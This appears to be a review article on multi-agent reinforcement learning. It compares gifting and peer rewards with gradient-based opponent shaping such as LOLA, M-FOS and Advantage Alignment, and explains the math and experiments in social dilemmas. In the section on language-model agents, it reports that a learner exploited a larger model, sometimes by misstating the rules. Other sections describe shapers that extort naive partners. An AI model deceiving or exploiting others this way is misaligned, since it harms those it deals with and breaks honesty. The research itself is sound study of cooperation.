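# Peer rewards and social-influence rewards as alternatives to gradient-based opponent shaping

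## Learning agents, social dilemmas and the games used to test them

Peer rewards and social-influence rewards change how artificial agents learn when several share an environment. With peer rewards, one agent gives another a reward, which the recipient learns to seek along with its other rewards. With a social-influence reward, an agent receives extra reward whenever its action changes what another agent does. Researchers have studied both mainly as ways to get self-interested agents to cooperate. Both are alternatives to gradient-based opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour by calculating how that behaviour will change another agent's next learning step.

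### How one agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. A reward is extrinsic if it comes from the environment itself rather than from another agent or a term the designer has added. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. The network's adjustable numbers are its parameters, written $\theta$.

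One run of the game from start to finish is an episode. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that moment on, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

$$G_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,l-t}\, r_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the reward at step $l$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is typically a little under 1. A common way to improve a policy is the policy gradient. In the form that Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, use, the agent plays an episode and then changes its parameters by

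$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\; G_t$$

$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and the learning rate $\beta$ sets how far to move. The update makes actions more probable if a high return followed them and less probable if the return was negative. Many implementations make the update less noisy by subtracting a baseline from $G_t$, where the baseline estimates the return the agent could have expected anyway.

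The formula has no term for other agents. They are part of the learner's environment and affect it only through its observations and rewards. But the other agents are learning too, so the environment keeps changing as each agent adapts to it.

### Why selfish learners end up defecting

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all are worse off if all defect. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version used throughout, each of two players either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

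| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 0 instead of −1. If the other defects, defecting yields −2 instead of −3. Defection is better in both cases, so it dominates. But two players who reason this way get −2 each, when they would have got −1 each by cooperating.

A learner that does no reasoning at all arrives at the same place. Let the two players cooperate with probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Multiplying out the table, player 2's expected payoff is

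$$V_2 = -2 + 2\theta_1 - \theta_2$$

The slope of player 2's expected payoff with respect to $\theta_2$ is −1 whatever player 1 does, so every gradient step lowers player 2's probability of cooperating. The slope with respect to $\theta_1$ is +2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, but the cooperator's own update includes only the loss of 1.

Repeating the game can in principle let players escape the dilemma, because they can then answer cooperation with cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out when a gradient learner would do so. They describe a strategy by two numbers, the chance of cooperating after the other player has cooperated and the chance of cooperating after the other has defected. The first minus the second is the player's degree of reciprocity. If cooperating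 lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other's by $b$, a player gains from cooperating more only when the partner's reciprocity exceeds $c/b$, which is one half for the table above. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, has a reciprocity of 1, well above this threshold. Strategies picked at random have an average reciprocity of zero, so a learner facing such partners is pushed towards defection from the start.

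Pairs of selfish gradient learners typically converge to mutual defection, but Wolfe and Plotkin found an exception in large groups. They simulated 2,500 learners, each playing all the others. When every learner had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely, it settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible collective payoff. This happened because slow learners kept reciprocating through the early collapse of cooperation, and the rest later benefited from cooperating with them. The effect is less reliable in small groups, with mixed outcomes for ten learners, and most experiments on peer rewards and influence use two to twelve. Letting agents choose whom they play is another possible remedy. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses this approach and notes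 that defection takes hold of the population under random matching.

Designers can sometimes succeed by training every agent on the group's total reward, but Yang and colleagues point out that this scales poorly to large populations and that self-interested parties may not agree to it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) add in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that an agent rewarded for the group's success often gets credit for what others did, a problem that worsens as the group grows. The total may also be unavailable, for instance because rewards are private.

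### The Stag Hunt: risk without temptation

Two motives drive defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Only fear is present in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing. A hunter who is sure the partner will hunt the stag has no reason to defect by hunting a hare. A hunter who doubts the partner may have a reason, because hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner will join with a probability above three quarters.

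In the Stag Hunt, both players hunting the stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A pair of learners can reach either one, depending on their starting strategies. They may need help only until they pass the tipping point beyond which their own learning leads them both to hunt the stag. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each learner's gradient always favours defection, so the payoffs have to change before cooperation can last.

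### The test worlds

Cooperating in a matrix game is a single labelled move, but a sequential social dilemma is played over many steps in a simulated world, so cooperating means following a policy, such as going to a river and cleaning it. Hughes and colleagues define these dilemmas by comparing payoffs in groups with different numbers of cooperators. Every player must prefer universal cooperation to both universal defection and being exploited, and must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both.

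**Escape Room**, from Yang and colleagues, is the simplest of the environments. Each of $N$ agents can be at a start position, a lever or a door. The door opens only if $M$ agents pull the lever. Each agent that pulls it receives a reward of $-1$. An agent that leaves through the open door receives $10$, and the episode ends. If fewer than $M$ agents are at the lever, any agent that changes position receives $-1$. An episode lasts at most five steps. The best possible total reward is 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 8 with three agents and two needed.

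Escape Room is in one respect harsher than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent that pulls the lever finishes with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would have had if nobody had moved. Extrinsic reward alone never makes pulling the lever worthwhile. Yang and colleagues designed the game to illustrate the need for incentives, so success in it is weaker evidence that peer rewards help in general.

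**Cleanup** is a public goods problem in which someone must give up reward to provide something everyone can use. Agents earn 1 for each apple they collect in a field. As waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, the rate at which apples appear falls linearly to zero. Each episode begins with so much waste that no apples grow. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns nothing and keeps the agent away from the apples. Hughes and colleagues use five agents. Yang and colleagues use two on a much smaller map, run 50-step episodes and remove the agents' means of punishing each other, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

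**Harvest** is a commons problem in which agents cooperate by limiting how much they harvest. Each apple is again worth 1, and apples regrow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot with three or more apples close by has a 5% chance per step of growing one. The chance is 2% with two apples nearby, 0.5% with one and zero with none. A patch picked clean stays bare until the episode ends, normally after 1,000 steps.

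*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original Harvest game. Its agents have a tagging beam that removes whoever it hits from play for 25 steps but has no direct effect on anyone's reward. In both Harvest and Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues replaced this with a fining beam that, when it hits, subtracts 1 from its user's reward and 50 from the target's. Nobody receives the 50 points, so every hit lowers the group's total by 51. The fining beam is already a crude peer incentive, since one agent uses it to reduce another's reward, so experiments that include it have a peer incentive even before a new one is added.

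Perolat and colleagues' learners illustrate the dilemma. For roughly the first 900 episodes they moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map, until they were collecting less than half as many apples as before. Returns recovered only after the agents began tagging one another, which kept some of them out of the game and so reduced harvesting.

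In **Coin**, as defined by Lerer and Peysakhovich in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), two players share a five-by-five board where coins in either player's colour appear. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players who each keep to their own colour do well. If both ignore colour, the other player loses 2 on half of all pickups, and the expected reward is 0, according to the documentation of the software library *JaxMARL* (2023). Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfishly trained agents learned to play this way, picking up every coin they could reach. Later work also uses a four-player version.

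Such worlds have no payoff table, so researchers have to test whether they are social dilemmas. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) does this by testing combinations of trained cooperative and defecting policies. In its version of Harvest, an agent does better by defecting however many others defect, but the group's total reward rises with each additional cooperator. Its version of Cleanup is also a social dilemma.

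### Measuring the outcome

The usual yardstick is the collective return, the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode. Some authors divide it by the number of steps. It leaves out who got what, so Perolat and colleagues pair it with a measure of equality built on the Gini coefficient, the standard index of income inequality. If agent $i$ ends with return $R_i$, and the sum in the numerator takes each pair of agents once, then

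$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} |R_i - R_j|}{N\,(R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N)}$$

Equal returns give $E = 1$. If one agent out of five takes everything, $E$ is 0.2, and with two agents $E$ cannot fall below 0.5 as long as neither return is negative. The formula makes sense only for positive totals, so it cannot be used with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above. For Harvest, researchers also report sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A low value means they ate the apples early.

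Collective return alone can be misleading. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that in some runs of Harvest, one agent never learned to pick apples. Collective return in those runs was very high because one fewer agent was depleting the apples, and they discarded the runs. When they trained agents in Cleanup directly on the group's reward, every solution with a collective return above 20 left at least one agent with zero or less.

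### Three ways to affect another agent's learning

The policy-gradient formula shows where one learner can influence another. The most obvious way is through the agent's own actions, which change what the other observes and earns. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner in Coin against a fixed partner. It learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but learned to cooperate with one that punished defection and then forgave. Gradient-based shaping also influences the other agent through actions, but chooses them by differentiating through that agent's learning step to find the policy that will steer it best. The standard example is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness).

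The two alternatives considered here are peer rewards and influence rewards. A peer reward is added directly to the recipient's reward, and so to the return $G_t$ that drives its update, while the giver can still take any action in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a peer reward of more than 1 for each act of cooperation would reverse the recipient's slope, and each such act is worth 2 to the giver. Such schemes are called peer incentivization.

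An influence reward is an extra term in the influencing agent's own reward that grows with the effect of that agent's action on another agent's behaviour. The term adds nothing to the other agent's reward, so that agent's learning changes only because the influencer has learned to act differently. Since the term measures the size of the effect and not its value to anyone, whether the influence is cooperative depends on the game and on how much weight the designer gives the term.

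## How gradient-based shaping works and what it requires

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced gradient-based shaping with LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They derived it by assuming that the other agent is a naive learner, meaning an ordinary policy-gradient learner that treats all other agents as part of the environment.

### Deriving the LOLA update

Let $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be the two agents' expected returns, which depend on both agents' parameters. A naive learner in agent 1's place would climb $V_1$ as it stands. A LOLA agent instead maximizes the return it expects once agent 2 has taken a learning step:

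$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $\eta$ is agent 2's learning rate. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

The product on the right is the gain or loss to agent 1 from what agent 2 is about to learn. Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, agent 1 can differentiate through it, and its update becomes

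$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \beta \left[ \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 \right]$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the extra term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures which changes in agent 2's policy would benefit agent 1. The cross-derivative $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect agent 2's learning. Together they push agent 1 towards policies under which agent 2, pursuing its own return, learns behaviour that benefits agent 1.

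Full differentiation would also produce a term for how $\theta_1$ changes the value to agent 1 of agent 2's step. Foerster and colleagues omitted this term to focus on steering the other agent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores it and treats it as essential to a stable method.

### Why LOLA needs a game with a past

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, let player 1 cooperate with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Then

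$$V_1 = -2 + 2q - p, \qquad V_2 = -2 + 2p - q$$

Player 1 gains when $q$ rises, since $\partial V_1/\partial q = 2$. But player 2's slope, $\partial V_2/\partial q$, is $-1$ for every $p$, so the cross-derivative is zero and LOLA's extra term, $\eta \times 2 \times 0$, is also zero. Only the naive gradient of $-1$ remains, so a LOLA agent learns to defect as a naive learner does.

The exact zero depends on these payoffs. Suppose instead that each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and that when only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Player 2's slope is then $-1 - p$. Player 1 can now affect the slope but cannot make it positive, and the extra term pushes player 1 towards defection.

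Repeating the game changes this, because player 1's policy can then react to past moves. Let player 1 cooperate with probability $x$ after player 2 has cooperated and $y$ after player 2 has defected. To keep the algebra short, let player 2 still cooperate with the same probability $q$ in every round, and ignore discounting. Player 1 now cooperates in a share $xq + y(1-q)$ of rounds, and player 2's slope becomes

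$$\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial q} = 2(x - y) - 1$$

It turns positive once $x - y$, player 1's reciprocity, exceeds one half. The cross-derivative is 2 for $x$ and $-2$ for $y$, so LOLA changes the two probabilities in proportion to

$$x:\; -q + 2\eta\,(2 - x + y), \qquad\quad y:\; -(1-q) - 2\eta\,(2 - x + y)$$

If $x$, $y$ and $q$ all start at one half, the slopes in $x$ and $y$ are $-0.5 + 4\eta$ and $-0.5 - 4\eta$. A naive learner, for which $\eta$ is effectively zero, lowers both and drifts into defection. A LOLA agent with $\eta$ above one eighth raises $x$ and lowers $y$, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. A peer reward does not need a history of play, because rewarding cooperation changes player 2's slope even in a single round. LIO also differentiates through the other agent's learning step, but uses the result to set the rewards it gives.

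### The original results

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated game with the same payoffs. Each policy consisted of one probability for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They ran each pairing 50 times with exact gradients. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost the −2 of constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases. When the LOLA agents estimated the gradients from sampled play, their average fell to −1.17 and they played tit-for-tat in 66% of cases.

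LOLA was one of the first demonstrations that self-interested learners could find reciprocity without a designer writing it into their strategy. But its reciprocity is not evidence of generosity, because against a naive learner the LOLA agent did better than its partner, averaging −1.28 to the partner's −1.54.

### What the calculation requires

The update requires agent 2's parameters and payoffs, which agent 1 cannot normally observe, and agent 1 also has to assume a learning rule and learning rate for agent 2. Foerster and colleagues tried replacing the true parameters with a model that agent 1 fits to agent 2's observed actions. On a three-by-three version of Coin, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they used the true parameters. With fitted models, about 60% were, not far above the 50% expected if players ignored colour.

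The assumed learning rule is also false whenever two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. It can lead to heavy losses in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a crash gave each player −100, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept going straight to force the other to swerve.

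Computation is a further obstacle. The cross-derivative has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent, and estimates of it from sampled play are noisy. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, describe LOLA's complexity as quadratic in the number of parameters and judge it impractical for language models. LOLA also models only one learning step ahead.

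### How later methods relaxed the requirements

In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA's outcome depends on how an agent stores its policy. In the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat when the policy was a table of probabilities but often ended in unconditional defection when it was a neural network. The worked example above shows how this can happen. With $\eta = 1$, an agent raises $x$ if it stores $x$, $y$ and $q$ as probabilities but lowers $x$ if it stores the same policies as log-odds, because the same learning rate then corresponds to a much smaller change in behaviour.

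POLA, a gradient-based shaping method, penalizes changes in the agents' behaviour instead of changes in their parameters. In the ideal version, which practical algorithms only approximate, two networks that behave identically therefore receive the same update. This makes a fitted model of the other agent much more useful, since it has to match only that agent's behaviour. With policies that could use the whole history of play, POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an agent that always defected. They did about as well with fitted models. POLA still needs the other agent's payoffs and an assumption about how that agent learns, and each update usually takes many simulated games.

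M-FOS, from Lu and colleagues, shapes the other agent without using derivatives of that agent's learning. It treats each episode as one move in a larger game. After each episode, the other agent learns by its own rule, and M-FOS picks its policy for the next one. Ordinary reinforcement learning or evolutionary search trains M-FOS to maximize its total return over 100 such episodes. M-FOS does not need to know the other agent's learning rule, and it can plan far beyond the next step. But it must train against learners over many of these 100-episode sequences. In the matrix games it still observes the other agent's policy, while in the Coin Game it sees only past play.

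Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, took a different approach and reduced shaping to a change in the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent could have expected. If $A_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s advantage at time $t$, agent 1 weights its action by

$$A_{1,t} + \lambda\gamma \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_{1,k} \right) A_{2,t}$$

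If the game has recently gone well for agent 1, the sum in brackets is positive and the formula reinforces actions that benefit agent 2. If the game has gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this reciprocity. The derivation assumes that agent 2 favours actions with higher expected returns, and the formula needs only first derivatives. Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's update has a similar form, under a restrictive condition on the other agent's policy gradients. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents, which adds up the terms for all the other agents.

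Advantage Alignment still requires the other agents' advantages, and hence their rewards, during training. It is unclear how easily others can reproduce the method. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) left it out of a tournament of shaping methods because it failed the paper's reproduction check.

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, removes the most privileged information. They train a network to serve as the agent's learning rule, using many simulated lifetimes against copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and observed moves. DUOS scored best on average across the five games in the tournament, but in Coin it learned to behave like a plain policy-gradient learner and showed no sign of shaping.

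In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation without an explicit shaping mechanism. They trained small sequence models, networks that can use the history of play to adapt to a partner during a game. Each model played half its games against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. The models converged to cooperation in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the models whom they were playing, the models ended up defecting against each other.

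Weis and colleagues attributed the cooperation to mutual pressure. A model that adapts during a game can be extorted, because a partner can make cooperation the model's best response while still taking more than an equal share. When they paired two models that had learned to extort, each pushed the other towards cooperating.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shapes what the other agent believes instead of its policy parameters, but its results in games with hidden roles were sensitive to tuning.

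### Shaping language-model agents

Two studies from 2025 applied shaping to language models, with very different results. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS to Gemma-2-2b, a small open model. The opponent updated its weights after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt contained the last moves and a running count of past outcomes, which gave the shaper information about how the opponent was changing.

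In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 4 and the cooperator 0. Two naive learners ended with 1.00 each. When one player was a shaper, it scored 3.96 and its opponent scored 0.10, although the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. In the Stag Hunt, the same method raised both players' average scores from 1.30 to 3.96, close to the maximum of 4.

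Garcia Segura and colleagues also obtained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only after raising the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then scored 5.88 and the opponent 2.86. So the shaper's incentives, not the shaping algorithm, determined whether it exploited or helped its opponent.

Piche and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, training it against current and earlier versions of itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents earned an average payoff of 2.96 per round. Without Advantage Alignment's shaping term, they averaged 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. In a bargaining game with free-form messages, the term raised the average payoff from 29.0 to 41.3.

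The resulting agents were also hard to exploit. A new learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent in the bargaining game learned to cooperate. When the same kind of learner was trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, it learned to exploit that model, sometimes by misstating the rules. But two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo3 7B, failed.

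### Shapers also exploit

A selfish shaper has no reason to stop at mutual cooperation if its partner will keep cooperating while the shaper defects. The table gives average rewards per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Shaper | Shaper's reward | Naive partner's reward | Each of two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA (Foerster and colleagues) | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| M-FOS (Lu and colleagues) | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 |
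| ShapeLLM (Garcia Segura and colleagues), different payoffs | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

LOLA's partner is better off than it would be with another naive learner, but the partners of the other two shapers are worse off, even though the total reward rises. With ShapeLLM, the total rises from 2.00 to 4.06 while the opponent loses nine tenths of its reward. Someone comparing only collective return would count this as a success for cooperation.

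M-FOS achieves its result by changing policy as its partner learns. It plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner becomes cooperative, then alternates between defection and a policy close to extortion. DUOS shows a similar pattern. By the end of 50 matches against the trained DUOS, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time.

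Shapers often cooperate with each other. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01, and copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. But this depends on training that includes other shapers. The M-FOS agents reached their score after training that began with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. In Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, where M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, it kept driving straight and had one of the two lowest scores against its own copies.

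Advantage Alignment leads to milder exploitation but does not eliminate it. In the bargaining game, Piche and colleagues' agents earned 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, who earned 37.1. To improve on shaping, a method based on peer rewards or influence therefore has to leave the other agents better off than a shaper would, but it should not have to be free of exploitation. Showing this improvement requires reporting each agent's reward as well as the total.

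## Gifting, where giving reward is an ordinary action

The simplest way to let one agent reward another is to give it an action for doing so. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced this idea as gifting. The agent keeps its usual actions and must learn through ordinary reinforcement learning when sending reward is worthwhile. It needs no access to other agents' parameters or payoffs, so it avoids the requirements that make LOLA hard to use. But it also cannot calculate how the recipient will learn from the reward.

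### Who pays for a gift

Lupu and Precup compared three rules for gifting. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent can give as often as it likes but loses whatever it gives. Under the fixed-budget rule, it starts each episode with a stock of reward that it can only give away, and giving does not reduce its own reward. Under the replenishable-budget rule, the budget starts empty and grows as the agent collects reward from the environment. Gifts received do not add to the budget, so agents cannot inflate one another's budgets.

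Both kinds of budget add reward to the system, while zero-sum gifts only transfer it between agents. With ten agents and a budget of 40 each, fixed budgets can add up to 400 points per episode. Agents might then do better by attracting gifts than by playing the game well. Lupu and Precup's return counts gifts as well as apples, so a budget could raise the average return even if agents collect no more apples. Zero-sum gifts cancel out in the average, so any improvement has to come from the game itself.

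### The Harvest experiment

Lupu and Precup tested the rules in the original version of Harvest, which has the tagging beam but no fines. They used ten agents and added a gifting beam with the same range, which splits a gift of 1 equally among the agents it reaches. The fixed budget was 40, and the replenishable one grew by 1 for every two apples collected. Each agent learned with a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward from each action. Such an agent starts by acting at random to explore, then increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate.

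For about 1,000 episodes, all the groups did equally well. Then the agents without gifts and those with either kind of budget began to overharvest, and their returns collapsed from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. The zero-sum agents dipped only slightly and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, almost 2,000 episodes before the rest. The other groups eventually recovered, so zero-sum gifting prevented the collapse but did not change the final outcome. The evidence is limited to one game and an average over four sets of training settings.

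Tagging accounts for much of the difference. As in Perolat and colleagues' earlier study, every group ended up protecting the apples by keeping some agents out of play. All the groups settled at the same average number of active agents, but the zero-sum groups got there much sooner. Lupu and Precup trace this to random exploration. An agent that acts at random will sometimes give, and under the zero-sum rule it loses reward whenever someone is in range. It can prevent this by tagging whoever is in front of it. Zero-sum agents therefore learned to aim before overharvesting had made tagging necessary. For most of the period when the other groups were collapsing, zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet kept more rivals out of play.

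If this explanation is right, much of the benefit came from the reward that givers lost, and little came from generosity. Lupu and Precup did not run a control in which agents lost reward for using the beam but nobody received any, which would show how much the gift itself mattered. They looked for signs of restraint by disabling both beams and re-running agents saved at different stages of training. All the groups eventually became greedy harvesters, but the zero-sum agents did so more slowly, and between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 they sometimes left isolated apples alone. Lupu and Precup believe that gifts had rewarded this restraint during training, though they did not measure which behaviour the gifts followed.

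Agents learned much less from budgeted gifts. Giving didn't change the giver's own reward, so an agent got no direct signal about whether its beam had reached another agent. Once the budget ran out, the action did nothing.

### Why a gift never pays in a single round

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) analysed zero-sum gifting in one-shot games, where all players choose once and at the same time. Each of $N$ players picks an ordinary action and a gift $g_i \geq 0$, which the other players share equally. Gifts change player $i$'s payoff by

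$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

A player that takes some action and gives $g_i > 0$ could take the same action, give nothing, and raise its payoff by exactly $g_i$, whatever the others do. Giving nothing therefore strictly dominates giving, so no pure Nash equilibrium (one in which players don't randomize) includes a gift.

Gifting therefore neither adds nor removes a pure equilibrium. If players follow an equilibrium of the original game and give nothing, no player gains by changing its ordinary action, because the original was an equilibrium, and no player gains by starting to give. Conversely, an equilibrium of the extended game contains no gifts, so it is also an equilibrium of the original game. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

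### How gifts can still change where learning ends

Gifting can help in games with more than one equilibrium, because learners may converge to a worse one. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Wang and colleagues asked whether gifting enlarges the basin of the best equilibrium in the Stag Hunt.

In their version, two players who hunt together get 2 each, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. Hunting alone pays $r$, which they set to −2, −6 or −10 for low, medium and high risk. If the partner hunts with probability $p$, hunting beats foraging when

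$$2p + r(1-p) > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

The threshold is 3/4 at low risk, 7/8 at medium risk and 11/12 at high risk. Two learners that both start below it will drift towards foraging.

Wang and colleagues then let each player choose whether to hunt or forage and whether to give a gift, making four possible actions. They calculated where exact gradient learning would lead from an even grid of starting policies. At every level of risk, gifting increased the share of starting points that led to joint hunting, and larger gifts increased it more.

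They explain this as a reduction in risk. At medium risk, hunting alone pays −6. If the partner forages but also gives 10, the lone hunter ends up with 4, which is more than the 1 that foraging normally pays. But in their one-shot model the gift does not depend on what the recipient does, so a recipient that foraged would also have received 10 and ended up with 11. The gift therefore adds a constant to the recipient's expected payoff, whatever its policy, and drops out of the gradient.

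In the exact calculation, then, the larger basin has to come from the extra actions and the reward the giver loses by taking them. Suppose each agent hunts without giving 50% of the time, hunts and gives 30%, forages without giving 10%, and forages and gives 10%. Hunting totals 80%, which is below the 7/8 threshold, so without gifting both agents would learn to forage. Giving lowers each agent's average payoff to about −3.5 before counting gifts received. Hunting and foraging without a gift both have payoffs above this average. The gradient also strengthens an action in proportion to how often the agent already takes it, so hunting without a gift grows much faster than foraging without one. As giving dies out, the total share of hunting passes 7/8, and both agents end up hunting.

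The risk-reduction explanation may still apply to learners that work from samples. A Deep Q-Network learns from a limited number of recent plays, so a gift that happens to coincide with hunting can raise the network's estimate of hunting's value. In a repeated game, a player can also make its gift depend on what the other player did in the previous round.

### What 1,024 runs per game showed

Wang and colleagues trained Deep Q-Networks from 1,024 random starting points in each game, with gifts of 10. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the best equilibrium. The three-player, four-player and repeated games all use the medium-risk payoffs.

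| Game | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, high risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Stag Hunt, medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Stag Hunt, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Stag Hunt, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Stag Hunt, repeated for 10 rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Assurance (a mismatch pays both players 0) | 56.8% | 63.3% |

Gifting helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous. Without gifting, the success rate fell from 25.4% to zero as the risk rose, while with gifting it stayed around 20%. Even with gifting, however, nearly four in five runs of the two-player Stag Hunts ended in foraging, as did more than nine in ten runs with four players.

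The decline in the low-risk game is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder, and that uncertainty about the partner favours foraging. They also found that gifts help only if they grow with the risk. A designer who adds a gifting action therefore needs some idea of how much agents will lose when cooperation fails.

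Joint hunting is stable without gifts, so the agents don't have to keep giving them. Wang and colleagues show a training run in which the agents gave gifts often at first, but by the end both were hunting and neither was giving.

### Why learners stop giving

In Lupu and Precup's experiment, gifting died out under all three rules. Agents with budgets still used the action occasionally, but only to wait after their budgets had run out. Lupu and Precup explain the decline as free riding. Whatever the others give, an agent does better by accepting their gifts and spending its own time on apples. This is true even when giving doesn't reduce the agent's own reward, because it takes up a step in which the agent could have moved.

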